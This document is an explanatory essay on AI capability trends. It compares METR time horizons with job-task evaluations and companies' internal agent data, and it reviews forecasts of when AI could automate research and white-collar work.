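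### Text tasks from ordinary jobs

Software tasks are a narrow sample of what people do at work. In over 60,000 evaluations, experienced workers have also graded AI answers to more than 6,000 text tasks based on the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%.

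These results look very different from METR's. GPT-4o came out in the same second quarter of 2024, and METR put its horizon at about six minutes. A model with that horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete only about 9% of METR's 90-minute tasks. But performance on METR's measure grew much faster than a rise of ten points in fifteen months would suggest.

The slope b helps to explain both the levels and the growth. Suppose three models each have a two-hour horizon, and each one's horizon then grows eightfold, to 16 hours. Their chances of success change like this:

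| Slope | 30-minute tasks | 2-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% → 73% | 50% → 65% | 40% → 55% |
| 0.6 | 77% → 95% | 50% → 86% | 23% → 65% |
| 3 | 99.8% → 100% | 50% → 99.99% | 0.2% → 95% |

With the steep slope, the model goes from almost always failing eight-hour tasks to reliably completing them, while its performance on short tasks barely changes. The researchers behind the workers' evaluations call this pattern a crashing wave. With the shallow slope, which they call a rising tide, performance improves by 13 to 15 points at every task length. They found that progress on the job tasks mostly followed the shallow slope. A crashing wave would give workers almost no warning, whereas a rising tide would give them years, because AI would already be doing their longer tasks some of the time.

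A shallow slope also makes the same test results imply much faster growth in the horizon. Suppose the success rate rises from 60% to 70% over fifteen months, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.56. At a slope of 0.6, that takes about three-quarters of a doubling, so the horizon doubles every 20 months. At a slope of 0.1, it takes 4.4 doublings, or one every three and a half months. The two sets of results can therefore both be right, but neither growth rate can be applied to the other set of tasks.

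The kinds of task also differ. A person may need 90 minutes to write a long letter because people read and type slowly, which isn't a problem for a model. A 90-minute software task is more likely to have steps that depend on each other, so that one mistake spoils the rest. METR scores most tasks by whether the program works, while the workers judged whether the output was of "minimally sufficient" quality, so a dull letter with no serious mistakes might pass.

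Both choices make the results more likely to show a broad rise. Excluding tasks that can't be done in text removes housework, laboratory work and most of the other activities where machines are weakest. If a stricter grader would find more faults in a long report than in a short email, the low standard raises scores most on long tasks. The results are good evidence that competence at written office tasks spread widely and steadily, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs.

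If the trend continues, models will complete most text tasks to the minimal standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Multiplying the odds of success by 1.56 every fifteen months gives a similar result, raising a 70% success rate to about 92% by the beginning of 2030. An office would still have to find the 3 to 12 unusable results in every hundred.

### Horizons in everyday research

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents finish the tasks that their own staff give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with extrapolations of METR's results. The extrapolated 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time, was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

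OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours are enough to fit METR's curve roughly. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

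The October horizon of 2.2 hours is far below the work week in METR's November estimates, which supports Naam's main point. The speed of progress depends on the success rate used. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the agents improved most at long tasks, which made the success curve's slope shallower. The 80% figures are only a rough guide because they rely on extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table.

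Part of the gap between company work and METR's tasks exists because METR times professionals who are new to the problem, as a freelancer would be, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the project. Two hours of that researcher's work might take a newcomer a day. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks themselves. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs tests.

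The time horizon can understate what agents can do on very well-defined work. Cotra points to agents that by early 2026 had completed, imperfectly, projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. A C compiler is well-defined because anyone can look up what it should do and use test programs to find where it falls short.

METR's November update also included tasks that are hard to specify. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and called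 for much more work of this kind.

Epoch AI got a similar result that month when it tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will do such work differ by more than twenty years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives one set of estimates for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) in 2047.

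The assumption makes the dates earlier. Someone who sees a 20% chance that it won't happen this century would name the year by which they consider it 40% likely, since 40 is half of the remaining 80. The word "every" makes the dates later, because AI could surpass nearly all accountants, programmers and translators and still miss the milestone because of one occupation that depends on long-standing personal relationships.

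*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports survey answers that Anthropic collected in August. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. Staff know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and those who responded may differ from those who didn't.

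One could agree with both Anthropic's staff and the expert panel, because a discovery requires AI to be extraordinary in one field, while the panel's milestone requires it to have no serious weakness in any office job. The more uneven AI remains, the longer the gap between the discovery and the milestone will be.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress in detail, expects both much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

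The group reached its date for the researcher in several ways:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Its earlier model, keeping only the cases that match METR's report on Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much AI speeds up research for each point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
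| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the help that staff say they get from AI | mid-2028 |

The rows rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement means less than it seems to. METR's report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before influenced the group more than any other source. Most of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's own data and its staff's impressions. If the speed-up at Anthropic turned out to be small, several of the dates would move later together.

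The forecast also depends heavily on the step from automating the researcher to automating all white-collar work. An automated researcher would still have to learn what good work looks like in thousands of occupations, often from people who have never written it down. The expert panel answered in April and May, before the summer's mathematical results and METR's report, so its members might give earlier dates now. But those events alone seem unlikely to move their dates by twenty years.

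### The reasons behind the disagreement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for early dates in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the computing power used for training was growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year and that better methods contributed a similar factor. Together they multiply what he calls effective compute by 10 every year, or by 10,000 every four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents with tools and memory.

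To translate compute into ability, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 would make it plausible that models could do an AI researcher's job, and that automated research could then compress a decade of improvements in methods into a year or less.

The compute trends can be measured, but comparing models with children assumes that models develop roughly as people do. No high-school student proves the Riemann hypothesis, and few models of late 2026 would be trusted to organise a school trip. Rating models on a single scale from preschooler to researcher hides the gaps that might keep a model from doing the whole job.

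Toner expects those gaps to last because more computing power does not remove many of their causes, such as unwritten knowledge. On this view, AI could transform mathematics and programming within a few years but remain an unreliable office manager for much longer. Forecasts based on average scores would not show this difference between fields.

The dates also depend on how agents learn. Narayanan expects that they must learn from costly real-world attempts, while Cotra thinks they could practise mostly in simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades to spread.

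In METR's comparison of benchmarks, driving improved with a doubling time of about 20 months, and computer use improved several times faster. Tesla could not let its cars learn by crashing, whereas developers could copy websites cheaply and let agents fail on them millions of times. How quickly competence spreads therefore depends on how many jobs are like using a website and how many are like driving. Booking travel is partly like driving, even though it happens on websites, because a replica can't reproduce an airline's decision about a refund or a customer's anger at a missed wedding, which are the parts that Narayanan worries about.

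### Forecasts that events have tested

In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate, which came from a different set of tasks, was about a work week. That is at the forecast's 80th percentile, so progress was faster than Cotra expected but within the forecast range.

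A year earlier, some forecasters had instead overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of under four hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5, if its central estimate is right.

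In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The group interprets METR's report on Anthropic as implying a speed-up of that size, and its members have moved their forecast dates earlier. However, METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, and outsiders can't examine the evidence that Anthropic removed. Another report could move the dates back by just as much.

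Naam's comparison is with an older forecast by several of the same people, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario's horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. Yet the group estimates that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was far too optimistic about how long agents can work reliably on real tasks, and possibly too cautious about how much unreliable agents can help.

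Forecasters have been most accurate at predicting how fast scores rise on well-defined software tasks. They have had far less practice predicting performance on work without a clear score, because few tests of such work existed before 2026. METR's first results on those tasks are close to zero and don't yet show a trend.
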